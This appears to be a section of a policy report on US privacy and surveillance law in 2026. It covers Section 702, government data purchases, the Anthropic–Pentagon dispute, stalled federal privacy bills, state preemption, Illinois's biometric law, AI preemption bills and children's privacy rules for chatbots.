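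That policy covers government requests. OpenAI's general privacy policy also lets the company volunteer information to the authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken its terms or the law. The case for this power became clearer in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police, and was heavily criticized for it. Requiring a warrant for every disclosure would prevent companies from warning the police in such cases, but broad discretion lets them report people who were writing fiction or venting their anger.

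### The lapse of Section 702

US intelligence agencies do not need an individual warrant for much of the foreign intelligence they collect. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorises them to require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies also obtain an American's messages when she writes to one of those foreigners, and FBI agents can later search the collection for her name. Because the law covers foreigners who use American providers, it might also cover their conversations with American chatbots.

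Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on how to renew it. Collection has continued under a one-year certification that a special court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the restoration in the annual defence bill.

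Members who want a warrant rule would let the FBI search for an American's communications only after a judge found probable cause. Their evidence of misuse includes a court opinion released in 2023 that described an improper search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Elizabeth Goitein argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026) that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

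Security officials reply that they often need to search before they could obtain a warrant. If agents find an American engineer's address in a foreign hacker's messages, she may be his next victim, and they would have no reason to suspect her of anything. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, NPR). That figure is a strong argument for keeping the programme but a much weaker one against a warrant rule, because it does not show how much of the briefing depends on searches for Americans.

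The dispute splits both parties. In April 2024 a House amendment requiring a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity searches, failed on a tie of 212 to 212. Republicans supported it by 128 to 86, and Democrats opposed it by 126 to 84. Jim Jordan and Jerrold Nadler, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wanted the warrant rule, while their counterparts on the Intelligence Committee, Mike Turner and Jim Himes, opposed it. Two years later a bipartisan group again held out for a warrant rule, in an overnight standoff that ended with a ten-day extension, according to Matthew Guariglia's EFF post *Keep Pushing* (2026).

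### Data the government buys

An agency that cannot get a warrant may be able to buy similar information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have maintained that the ruling does not cover location records that a data broker sells to anyone who pays. A report that the intelligence agencies released in 2023 acknowledged that such data could reveal intimate details about people. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators in March 2026 that the bureau bought commercial data and that the data had produced valuable intelligence.

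Data brokers can obtain chats without the chatbot company's involvement. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with about eight million users had copied conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and that the extensions' publisher shared them with a data broker. Comprehensive state privacy laws exempt government bodies, so they do not stop an agency from buying such records. Strict limits on collection and sale would, however, leave brokers with less to sell.

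The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would prohibit law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 to 199 in April 2024, with many members of each party on both sides, but the Senate did not vote on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could keep buying the same data. That would put investigators at a disadvantage, but it is also a reason to restrict data brokers' sales to everyone. In March 2026 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, included a similar ban in a wider surveillance bill.

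Data that agencies already hold has produced a more partisan dispute. On 3 December 2026, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) announced a bill that would let people sue to stop agencies from improperly sharing their records. McClain Delaney presented it as a response to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, whose staff had obtained sensitive records from several agencies. All four cosponsors are Democrats. Republicans who support a warrant rule for the FBI might agree with much of the bill, but voting for it would also mean criticising their own president.

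### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The size of large datasets once gave people some protection because no agency had enough analysts to read them. AI systems can now read messages, match accounts and summarise what they find about each person. The use of AI for surveillance became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep its contract's restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

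The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in it. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. Both men could be right about the law, because analysing purchased data might be mass surveillance in Amodei's sense and still be lawful.

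The Pentagon also had an argument unrelated to surveillance. It did not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions its software could support, since a dispute over the contract's wording might interrupt an operation. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But a company does not have to sell a product for every lawful use, and the government could have bought from a competitor.

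Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon and, after criticism, added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The Pentagon accepted this limit after refusing a similar one from Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute was partly about who would set the terms.

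Reactions in Congress followed party lines more closely than the votes on Section 702 had. Most Democrats who commented criticised the Pentagon. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, proposed writing limits on military AI into law. But Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the way the Pentagon had treated an important supplier. A ban on buying data without a warrant would settle part of Amodei's complaint for every AI company, and members of both parties have already voted for and against such a ban.

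## State laws, private lawsuits and the failure of the federal bills

Votes on government surveillance split both parties, but the dispute over a commercial privacy law is mostly between Republicans and Democrats. The two parties agree on many of the clauses. The federal bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026 all included rights for people to see, correct and delete their data, and extra limits on sensitive data. Negotiators have struggled more over whether a federal law should displace state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue under it.

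### How much state law survives

The federal wiretap statute is a floor, meaning that states may pass stricter laws. It lets one participant record a call without telling the other, but California requires everyone's consent, and both laws apply there. A federal ceiling would override stricter state laws. The SECURE Data Act, for example, would let companies sell sensitive data with a person's consent, and Maryland could no longer ban the sale.

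How many state laws a federal ceiling displaces depends on its wording. The 2022 bill would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, but it exempted a long list of them, including Illinois's law on biometric data. The SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court has called similar phrases in other statutes "deliberately expansive", according to a Congressional Research Service report that Fitzgerald quoted to the House subcommittee in June 2026.

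Fitzgerald attached a list of state laws that EPIC thinks the clause would displace. It includes the comprehensive privacy laws, eavesdropping statutes, limits on robocalls, genetic privacy laws in 11 states, and every state's laws on data breaches and non-consensual intimate images. Some of these entries look doubtful, because the federal pensions statute has a similar clause and the Supreme Court has let state laws stand when their connection to pensions was remote. But companies would have a reason to invoke the clause whenever someone accused them of misusing data, and courts could take years to settle which laws the clause displaces.

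Fitzgerald prefers a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further. The federal statutes on credit reports, video rentals and drivers' records all do this, and no wave of state laws on those subjects has followed. That record is weaker evidence of what would happen under a general privacy law, because 23 states have already passed their own.

### Who can sue

Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis lives in Virginia and asks a chatbot about her symptoms. She then learns that the company trained on her questions without the opt-in consent that state law requires for health data. Unless an exception covers the training, the company has broken the law, but only the attorney general can enforce it. A private right of action would let her sue the company herself.

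Legislators can make that right strong or nearly useless. They can require proof of injury, which she might not have, since training on her questions has probably cost her no money. They can make her notify the company or a regulator before she sues, or give the company a cure period, during which it can avoid the case by fixing the violation. They also decide how much she can win. If she can recover only her actual losses, few lawyers will take the case. If the statute sets a fixed sum for each violation, thousands of people with small claims can sue together, and the company could owe a large amount.

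The 2022 bill offered a limited right to sue. People could have sued only after the law had been in force for two years, and only after giving the FTC and their state's attorney general 60 days to decide whether to take the case. They could have won compensation for actual losses, a court order and legal fees, but no fixed sum. The 2024 bill would generally have given a company 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the harm was substantial, such as a loss of $10,000 or more.

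The SECURE Data Act has no private right of action, and it would require the FTC and state attorneys general to give a company 45 days to cure a violation before taking any action. Fitzgerald cites the example of Texas's suit accusing the insurer Allstate of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the bill, Allstate could have escaped a penalty by stopping within 45 days. A cure period makes sense for a missing link on a website but works poorly for AI training. A company can stop using someone's chats within 45 days, but it may have no practical way to remove them from a finished model.

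In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people must show concrete harm to sue in federal court, even when Congress has given them a right to sue. Most of the class in that case could not recover because the credit agency had never sent their misleading files to anyone. Someone whose data a company only used to train AI could face the same objection.

### Face scans and fingerprints in Illinois

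Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people claim fixed damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a suit against the theme park company Six Flags, which had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the written consent the law requires. The court held that his family did not have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

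Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit over software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. More than a million people received roughly $400 each. In 2021 the company shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. Clearview AI had copied billions of photos from the web to build a face recognition service for the police. It could not afford a large payment, and in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the people in its database a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million. They will therefore profit if Clearview's business grows.

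Businesses' main argument comes from another case. In 2023 the same court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, had violated the law each time a worker scanned a finger to use a company computer, not just the first time. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion, although nobody had alleged that the fingerprints were stolen or misused. A company facing a figure like that may settle even a weak case. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once, which removed the most extreme totals but kept the fixed sums.

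Privacy advocates can cite Texas in arguing for private lawsuits. Texas also restricts the collection of biometric data, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. The state first used it against Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022, more than a decade after the legislature passed it and about a year after the Illinois settlement. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, so a public enforcer can win more than private plaintiffs do. But private lawyers in Illinois sued seven years before Texas did, and the Texas money went to the state.

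Some companies changed their products because of these laws. Everalbum turned on face recognition automatically in every American state except Illinois, Texas and Washington. Of those three, only Illinois lets individuals sue over violations, which suggests that a clear rule has some effect whoever enforces it.

The same arithmetic explains the resistance to private suits over AI training, because a fixed sum for each person in a large dataset could exceed the value of most companies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow such suits with minimum damages of $1,000, so at least one Republican senator accepts them. But in Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard*, Ruth Whittaker of Third Way calls them a "red line" for Republicans generally.

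### Three bills in four years

The table compares the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) and the SECURE Data Act.

| | ADPPA, 2022 | APRA, 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated it | Leaders of both parties in the House committee, with the Senate committee's senior Republican | McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell | House Republicans |
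| State laws | Displaced if "covered by" the bill, with listed exceptions | Largely the same | Displaced if they "relate to" the bill |
| Private suits | Limited | Limited | None |
| Civil rights | Banned discriminatory uses of data | Same at first, then removed | Bans only what federal civil rights law already forbids, and the FTC cannot enforce the ban |
| Outcome | Committee approved it 53 to 2; no floor vote | Committee cancelled its markup | Hearing split by party; not enacted |

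The 2022 bill came closest to passing. Three of the "four corners", the senior Democrat and Republican on each chamber's commerce committee, agreed to it. Cantwell, the fourth, did not, partly because she thought the enforcement provisions were too weak. The only two members who voted against the bill in committee were California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker and also a Californian, declined to bring it to the floor after the state's leaders objected to losing parts of their law. A coalition of 48 groups, including civil rights and consumer organisations, had urged her to hold a vote. According to Brookings, some influential California members would have defied Pelosi if she had held one. The House might well have passed the bill, but it would then have gone to the Senate committee that Cantwell controlled.

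In 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers agreed on a bill, which they had failed to do two years earlier, and a House subcommittee approved it on 23 May. Some Republicans objected to its civil rights section, which banned companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate. McMorris Rodgers removed it, and many Democrats and advocacy groups withdrew their support. The change did not win over Republican leaders. Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, reportedly warned her not to hold the full committee's markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed the private right of action. The House committee cancelled the markup on 27 June, the day it was scheduled.

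After Republicans won control of both chambers, IAPP reported in January 2025 that Cruz expected a hard reset on privacy and that Brett Guthrie, the House committee's new chair, also wanted to start over. Guthrie gave the work to a group of committee Republicans under John Joyce of Pennsylvania. Joyce said its task was to find a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). The group worked for 15 months and read more than 250 submissions. Democrats had no part in the drafting. Committee aides said that large technology companies had none either, according to Axios' *Hill Republicans give federal data privacy another go*.

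The subcommittee divided by party when it considered the bill on 3 June 2026 (StateScoop, 2026). Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called it "an appalling betrayal of hardworking Americans". Kim Schrier, a Democrat from Washington state, understood the importance of preemption but feared the bill would be a "net loss" for her constituents, according to EPIC (2026).

A coalition of 18 state attorneys general also opposed the bill, as did California's privacy agency, LaCasse reported. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection objected that a federal ceiling would stop the state's legislature from responding to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, so its concern was about laws it might want later.

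Whittaker heard in the spring that a markup of the SECURE Data Act could come as early as June, but rated the bill's chances of becoming law in this Congress "pretty low". In late July ITIF was still urging both parties to take up the bill. Energy and Commerce members spent part of September on a narrower children's data bill instead. The SECURE Data Act has not become law and will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins.

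### Kerry's matrix

In 2019 Cameron Kerry of Brookings sorted the issues in privacy legislation by how complex they were and how much people agreed about them.

| | Considerable agreement | Sharp disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to write | Implementation issues | Endgame issues |
| Harder to write | Solvable issues | Hard issues |

Rights to access and delete data seem to belong on the left of the table, since every serious bill includes them. Data minimisation fits the description of a hard issue, because a small change in wording decides which business models survive, and the two sides want different wording. Kerry put preemption and private lawsuits among the endgame issues. Older statutes offer plenty of models for drafting these provisions, but they require a political choice that nobody wants to make until the rest of the bill is settled.

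This explains how lawmakers could agree on most of a bill and still not pass it. A Democrat can accept a federal ceiling on state rules if the federal rules are strong, and a Republican may tolerate some private suits if the duties are clear and modest. Each side's position on preemption and private suits therefore depends on the wording of the hard issues, and a late change to that wording can undo a settled compromise. This is roughly what happened in 2024, when McMorris Rodgers removed the civil rights section and lost the support of people who had already accepted the preemption clause.

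Agreement also did not carry over from one Congress to the next, and the 2026 bill dropped the necessity test that its two predecessors had included. Kerry helped write a 2020 report on how to bridge the gaps on the hard and endgame issues, and he now finds those gaps much wider than they were then.

### Strong rules in exchange for preemption

That 2020 report proposed that Congress displace most comprehensive state laws in exchange for strong federal rules and some right for Americans to sue over substantial injuries. Kerry sees little chance that a comprehensive bill could pass without such a bargain.

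There is good evidence that Democrats would accept it. Most of them voted for it in committee in 2022. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it protected people at least as well as Colorado's law. Frank Pallone told the June hearing that a compromise like the earlier ones was "the only path forward", but he also insisted that a federal law exceed the strongest state protections. That condition is harder to meet than it was in 2022, because states have since passed stricter rules. California's deletion system for data brokers, for example, opened this year.

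The evidence about Republicans is more mixed. They accepted the trade in the 2022 committee vote, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, but their leaders stopped it in 2024, when Republicans had a House majority. Guthrie has described the SECURE Data Act as the product of a "different environment", in which his party did not need to write a bill that a Democratic president would sign. Republicans may have backed the 2022 compromise partly because they expected something worse without it.

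Businesses value uniformity, but it is hard to say how much. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the hearing that the patchwork of state laws could cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. Those figures match a 2022 ITIF estimate that covered ten years and assumed every state had passed its own law. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance testified that the existing laws were "remarkably consistent". If so, a company that complies with Virginia's law has already done most of the work of complying with the others. Goodloe's stronger point was that states had amended their laws at least 30 times, so the consistency may not last. The more the laws diverge, the more businesses should be willing to concede to get a single rule.

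Exemptions for state laws could make preemption easier for Democrats to accept. The 2022 bill would have preserved Illinois's biometric law and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, which are protections in two of the states with the most to lose. But each exemption makes the national rule less uniform, and with 23 state laws in place, many more legislators would ask for one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Roll Call that exceptions to preemption could be "tricky".

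Congress could also set a ceiling that expires. In 1996 it barred states from regulating parts of the credit reporting business until the start of 2004. As the deadline approached, lenders wanted the bar extended, which gave consumer groups bargaining power. Congress made the bar permanent in 2003, but the same law gave everyone a free credit report each year and new protections against identity theft. An expiring ceiling in a privacy law could force a similar negotiation, though consumer groups might object that the 1996 ceiling never expired.

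### Compromise now or wait

In *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*, ITIF argues that both parties should take the available deal because neither can pass a privacy law alone and each new Congress discards the last one's work. It recommends starting with the SECURE Data Act, whose minimisation clause and lack of private lawsuits match most state laws. It thinks enforcement by the FTC and the attorneys general would cost much less than private litigation. Where civil rights law has gaps online, ITIF would have Congress amend the civil rights statutes instead of adding a section to a privacy bill.

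The prediction that neither party can act alone is probably right, but the proposed compromise is lopsided. ITIF asks Democrats to draw their amendments from the prevailing state laws, which already resemble the bill, and asks Republicans only to stay open to stronger protections that do not complicate compliance. Democrats who want a necessity test or a right to sue would get neither.

EPIC would rather have no federal law than the SECURE Data Act. Fitzgerald's argument goes beyond the minimisation clause. Twelve states, with 80 million people, require companies to obey a browser setting that opts a person out of targeted advertising and data sales everywhere at once. The bill would override this requirement and give the Commerce Department three years to report on whether such a tool is feasible. Nineteen of the 22 state laws that existed in June require companies to assess the risks of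 some kinds of data processing, but the bill does not. It also lacks the ban on manipulative consent screens that more than a dozen states have adopted.

Whether the bill would be worse than nothing depends on where a person lives. Californians would lose a great deal, but people in Georgia or Ohio, which have no comprehensive law, would gain rights to see and delete their data, an opt-out from data sales and a consent rule for health information. By Watts's count, 135 million Americans live under laws like Kentucky's. California has about 39 million more, which leaves nearly half the country with no comprehensive law. For those people, EPIC's claim holds only over time, because the ceiling would prevent their states from passing something better. Congress has rarely amended its privacy statutes and has not changed the main rules of the 1998 children's privacy law since passing it, so a weak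 ceiling could last for decades.

A bill that gave people the SECURE Data Act's rights but let states set stronger protections would answer most of EPIC's objection and immediately help people in states without a privacy law. But it would add another set of rules for businesses without removing any, so they would have little reason to support it.

### AI and the new version of the bargain

In 2023 party leaders described a privacy law as the first step in regulating AI. But when House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, their aides expected privacy and AI legislation to move on separate tracks, according to Axios. The aides thought a privacy law would help the AI discussions and said an AI bill remained a top priority. Thierer still thinks Congress probably has to settle privacy first if it wants to replace the states' AI laws, because differing state laws raise the same problem in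 both areas.

Handling privacy and AI in separate bills could make it harder to get companies to accept strong federal privacy rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. Technology companies now care about state AI laws as well as state privacy laws, and some of these overlap. If an AI bill preempted the state rules that concern AI developers most, they would have less reason to accept a strict privacy law to preempt the rest. AI also gives Democrats another reason to fear a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules. Fitzgerald told Roll Call that technology changes too quickly for states to wait for Congress, which was still using notice and consent as its model when chatbots arrived.

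Republicans first tried to block state AI laws. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from restricting AI models and automated decision systems. Its sponsors cut it from ten years to five, but the Senate still rejected it 99 to 1. In November 2025 House leaders proposed adding a freeze on state AI and automated-decision laws to the annual defence bill. California's privacy agency announced its opposition, according to the Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law*. Congress left the freeze out of the bill.

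The next attempt had Democratic support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June 2026, a day after the SECURE Data Act hearing, they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them.

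The draft was the kind of bargain Kerry recommends, on a narrower subject. Developers of the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, for three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models. The ban would not cover generally applicable laws or laws on how people deploy and use AI, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

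Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The criticism influenced the bill that the same six members introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only state rules on catastrophic risk, meaning those on safety transparency, audits and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). House leaders referred the bill to two committees, and it has not become law.

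### Which training rules each bill would reach

The June draft would have affected at least one state rule about personal data in training. Trahan's office said it would displace AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. The immediate loss would have been small because AB 2013 names no penalties or enforcement agency, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out, and it leaves out public information. But the draft offered nothing in its place. Its transparency reports covered a model's uses and risks, and Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft did not mention data scraping.

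Other state rules are harder to classify because experts disagree on what makes a law "generally applicable". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that all anyone can say for certain is that such a law does not single out AI. Maryland's data minimisation rule clearly meets that condition, but Connecticut's duty to disclose the training of large language models does not, even though it is part of a general privacy statute. California's AB 1008, which extends ordinary privacy rights to AI systems that can output personal information, could be described as either a general privacy law that also covers AI or a law about AI. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* warns that it may require developers to alter their systems whenever someone asks for deletion, and a duty to change a model's training looks much like regulation of its development.

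The table sets out the likely effect of each bill. No court has interpreted these clauses.

| State rule | SECURE Data Act | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's limit on collecting data | Displaced | Survives | Survives |
| California's AB 1008 | Displaced with the rest of the state's privacy law | Unclear | Survives |
| Connecticut's disclosure of model training | Displaced | At risk | Probably survives |
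| California's AB 2013 | Unclear | Displaced for three years | Probably survives |
| Illinois's biometric law | Probably displaced | Survives | Survives |

A federal privacy law on the Republican model would remove more of the states' limits on AI training than either of the AI bills would. People whose data developers use would lose the protection of Maryland's necessity test and their right to sue under Illinois law, and the SECURE Data Act's exception for internal research might exempt developers from the federal limits too.

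### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) reports that Pallone is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee and has promised a "bold agenda" to restrain large technology companies. Bracy lists federal privacy legislation among the likely priorities of both chambers' commerce committees. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat from a Republican member of Pallone's committee and could join the committee.

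Pallone can set the agenda, but he cannot pass a law without Republicans. President Trump can veto a bill until January 2029, and 41 senators can block most bills before they reach him. Some Republicans may prefer to negotiate while Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats may prefer a partial deal to none. Kerry raised this possibility in April, but pointed out that similar incentives had not produced a law in earlier years. Pallone's position could also make a deal harder, because a bill that exceeded every state's protections would go further than the 2022 compromise that Republicans accepted.

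Hearings and investigations need no Republican votes, so they will probably come first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists plans to examine Nvidia, data centres, government surveillance and the technology industry's ties to the White House. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy to expect close scrutiny of the FTC, including the cases it chooses not to bring. EPIC expects a wave of new bills and told its supporters it would promote its model legislation on children's privacy, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room"* (2026).

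States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats also won governorships, attorney general posts and legislative chambers in November, and David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, thinks those states could reconsider stalled privacy and AI bills. Each state law that passes in 2027 will give businesses another reason to want a federal law that limits what states can require, and will give more state officials a law of their own to defend against it.

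## Children's data

Congress has come closer to agreeing on children's data than on any other part of commercial privacy law. In March 2026 the Senate passed a children's privacy bill without objection. In June the House passed its own version after Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated a compromise. Their parties had split over the SECURE Data Act only weeks earlier. Neither children's bill had become law by early December.

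### The 1998 law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a commercial website or app to obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The company must also notify the parent directly and post a notice online, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. It might verify consent by, for example, charging a small sum to the parent's credit card or having the parent sign a form. The parent can later ask to see the data and can stop the company from collecting more.

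The law covers every commercial service directed to children, such as a cartoon game. A service for the general public has to comply only if it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. According to the Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard*, a platform such as Instagram is responsible only when someone directly informs it of the child's age. This gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13 and Anthropic's exclude everyone under 18, so a ten-year-old who claims to be older loses the law's protection until the company learns otherwise.

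COPPA also protects only information that a service collects online from the child herself. It does not cover a father's blog post about his son's asthma. It probably does not cover a developer that copies a public page where a ten-year-old has written about her school, because the child is not the developer's user. Most web scraping for AI training therefore falls outside COPPA.

### The FTC's 2025 rule

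The FTC sets COPPA's detailed requirements by rule, and appointees of both parties approved the latest revision. The commission first adopted it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. President Trump then froze rules that agencies had not yet published. The FTC reviewed the revision under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and approved it again with minor changes, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children's Privacy Rule*. The FTC published the revision that April as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). It took effect on 23 June 2025, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

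Under the revised rule, parents can agree to a service using their child's data without also agreeing to the service sharing that data with other companies, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC's commentary says that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral (Data Protection Report, *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement*, 2025). If a talking toy sends a child's questions to a speech recognition company so that the toy can answer, that disclosure is probably integral. But the toy's maker needs the parent's separate consent to let the speech company train a model on the recordings.

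The requirement applies only to disclosures to third parties. A chatbot company that trains on its own young users' conversations does not disclose them to anyone, so it would need only the parent's general consent.

The rule's retention limits may restrict a company's own training more, since a company cannot keep a child's data indefinitely. The FTC had already applied the older rule to training data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and did not fully delete them when parents asked. The FTC noted that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for improving Alexa's speech recognition. In other cases the agency has made companies destroy models built with children's data.

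### The Guthrie–Pallone deal

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, began as a Republican bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 measures into it in March 2026 and approved it on a party-line vote. Democrats objected that it would displace too many state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The committee postponed a separate children's privacy bill because the two sides were still negotiating.

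Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal on 22 June that added privacy rules for children and teenagers and a registry of data brokers, and let states pass stricter laws. The House passed the bill on 29 June by 267 to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The leaders used an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes.

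The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would raise the age below which companies need parental consent to 14. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 would give or refuse consent themselves. Companies could not use personal data to target advertising at anyone under 18, or keep a minor's data longer than is "reasonably necessary" to provide the service the minor requested. Minors or their parents could have data corrected or deleted.

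The retention limit resembles Maryland's necessity test, which House Republicans left out of the SECURE Data Act. Unlike that bill, the KIDS Act has no broad exception for internal research. It would prohibit social media platforms from doing product research on users under 17, except to improve privacy or safety or to comply with the law. It would also let states pass stricter rules, which the SECURE Data Act would prevent. So Republican leaders accepted for minors much of what Democrats had wanted for everyone, though only the FTC and state officials could enforce the KIDS Act.

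The bill's limits on AI training are less clear, because the privacy rules do not mention training. A company that wanted to keep a 15-year-old's homework questions for training would have to argue that training was part of the service she requested. If it had collected the questions for another purpose, it would need her consent to a material change in how it used them. The limit on collection also has an exception for anything the FTC's COPPA regulations authorise, and those regulations would include the consent rules. A company might therefore argue that the girl's consent lets it collect more than the service needs. The exception in the Senate's bill covers only collection that federal or state law requires or "specifically" authorises, which leaves less room for that argument.

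The broker registry would require companies that sell data they know is about minors, but did not collect from them, to register with the FTC each year, describe what they sell and report data breaches. The FTC could charge each company at least $22,500 a year. But the companies could keep selling the data, and families would get no equivalent of California's single deletion request.

### The chatbot provisions

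The KIDS Act's chatbot rules apply to companies that offer chatbots directly to consumers, when the company knows or should have known that a user is under 17. They exempt services in which chat is incidental to another purpose. A company would have to:

- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system at the start of the first conversation, and again whenever she asks;
- give her the details of a crisis hotline if she raises the subject of suicide;
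- have reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot advises her to take a break after three hours of uninterrupted use;
- have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

The company also could not offer her a chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist.

These rules govern what a chatbot tells a minor but don't limit what the company does with the conversation. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening would never reach the three-hour threshold. The bill's stricter safeguards, which include turning off features that encourage compulsive use, apply to platforms where people share content under searchable usernames, so they probably don't cover an ordinary chatbot. The bill would also commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health,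 and stricter rules might have to wait for its results.

### The Senate's objections

The Senate had passed its own privacy bill, the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, which supporters call COPPA 2.0, by unanimous consent on 5 March (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026). Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the 1998 law as a House member, sponsored it with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. Like the House version, it bans targeted advertising to minors and limits the collection and retention of their data. The Senate had approved an earlier version in 2024, by 91 to 3, in a package with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that stalled in the House.

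The House and Senate again disagreed over the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2026. The Senate's version would impose a "duty of care", requiring platforms to use reasonable care in their design to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The House put a weaker version into the KIDS Act, which would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales.

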